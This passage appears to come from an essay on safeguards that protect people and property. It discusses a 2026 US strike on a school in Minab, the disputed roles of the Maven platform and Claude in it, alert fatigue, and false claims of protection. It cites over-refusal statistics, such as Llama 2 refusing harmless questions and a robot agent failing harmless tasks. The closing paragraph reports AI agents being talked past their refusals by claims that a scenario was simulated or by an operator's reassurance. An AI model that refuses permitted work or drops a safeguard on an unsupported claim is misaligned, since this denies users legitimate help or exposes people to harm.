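The 2019 record of these changes never reached the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

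Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the record. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the military had kept "revalidating" the school as a legitimate target. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the school's football pitch was already visible from space, so the imagery's age can't fully explain the mistake.

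The US military also has an optional process called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the platform that the military used to develop targets.

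The case also shows a limit of the rule of doubt in Article 52(3). The rule names schools as an example, but it does not help if the people applying it are sure that a school is something else. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials thought the building was an arms depot. If CNN's sources are right, though, the officials had a reason to doubt this and did not act on it. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

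How much AI contributed to the error in the Minab strike is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that human error was more likely. In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who gave AI a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. They said the Maven targeting platform had included the site among its recommended targets and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike.

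Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter. Accounts also conflict on the role of Anthropic's Claude, which ran within Maven. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school as a target. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

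The false record was years old and could have led to the same strike without any AI. But AI may have left people less time to notice the error, and staff who expected Maven to flag old data had less reason to look for it themselves. Bloomberg also reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts.

A basic check would have taken little effort compared with the harm. If looking at a recent image of each site took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one day's work for seven desks staffed around the clock. Since the strike, US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI may be well suited to this job if it compares the record with newer evidence rather than just rereading the record.

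### When false alarms make a safeguard useless

One objection to stopping at a 1 in 1,000 chance is that the system would be unusable. Language models have already had this problem. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of these questions outright with its default instructions and 14% without those instructions. The model seems to have reacted more to words like "kill" than to what the questions meant. A larger test, OR-Bench (2024), found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

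Those models are obsolete, but some of the same problems appeared in the newer robot experiments. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did not finish a quarter of the harmless tasks with Alt's simulated arm.

People also learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing software. Many of these overrides were probably justified, but the habit can lead people to dismiss genuine alerts too. If a detector catches 99% of protected entities but staff dismiss half of its alarms without looking, only 49.5% of the entities are saved. A detector that catches 80% would save more if staff investigated every alarm. The stopping rule accounts for this only if *D* includes the damage that each false alarm does to people's attention.

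This is a good argument against careless alarms, but not against low thresholds. Designers can make each stop less disruptive, for instance by having a robot set the box aside and continue with the next one. They can also use a second check to clear most false alarms before a person sees them. Better definitions can reduce both kinds of error at once, as the added examples and counterexamples did in Beno's test of checks on coding agents.

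If false alarms remain common in one kind of work, it is better to let people bypass the safeguard for that work alone, as the table saw does for cutting aluminium, than to have them switch it off for good.

### False claims of protection

The other objection is that people will pretend that they or their property are protected. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers disguised as aid workers freed 15 hostages from FARC guerrillas. President Álvaro Uribe later admitted that one of the soldiers had worn the Red Cross emblem. Nobody died in the rescue, but such tricks give armed groups a reason to distrust real aid workers.

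A claim that an item is protected is evidence, and its strength depends on how often people make such claims falsely. Suppose one item in 1,000 is protected and every protected item comes with a claim. If 1% of ordinary items also come with one, a claim raises the chance that an item is protected to about 9%. If half of ordinary items do, the chance is about 0.2%. Even that justifies stopping when missing a protected item is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

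But a needless stop can do much more harm when someone has falsely claimed protection. A smuggler who writes "live animals" on a crate may get it past an inspection, and a fighter dressed as a civilian may kill the soldiers who spare him. For this reason, Additional Protocol I prohibits *perfidy*, which includes pretending to be a civilian to kill, injure or capture an enemy. It also prohibits misuse of the red cross emblem, whatever the purpose.

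Penalties and signed emblems make false claims riskier or harder to make, but a system can also limit what a claim achieves. An unsupported claim could justify a short pause and a check, while a lasting exemption would require evidence. Somebody would then open the smuggler's crate carefully instead of letting it straight through.

The same caution should apply to claims that something is *not* protected. These are more dangerous to believe, because a system that wrongly believes them may cause *H*, while one that wrongly believes an item is protected usually loses *D*. The agents in the recent experiments often trusted these claims too readily. Anthropic's models attacked real companies after their prompts told them everything was simulated, and in Alt's experiment, a single reassurance from the operator often made a robot agent do something it had just declined to do.
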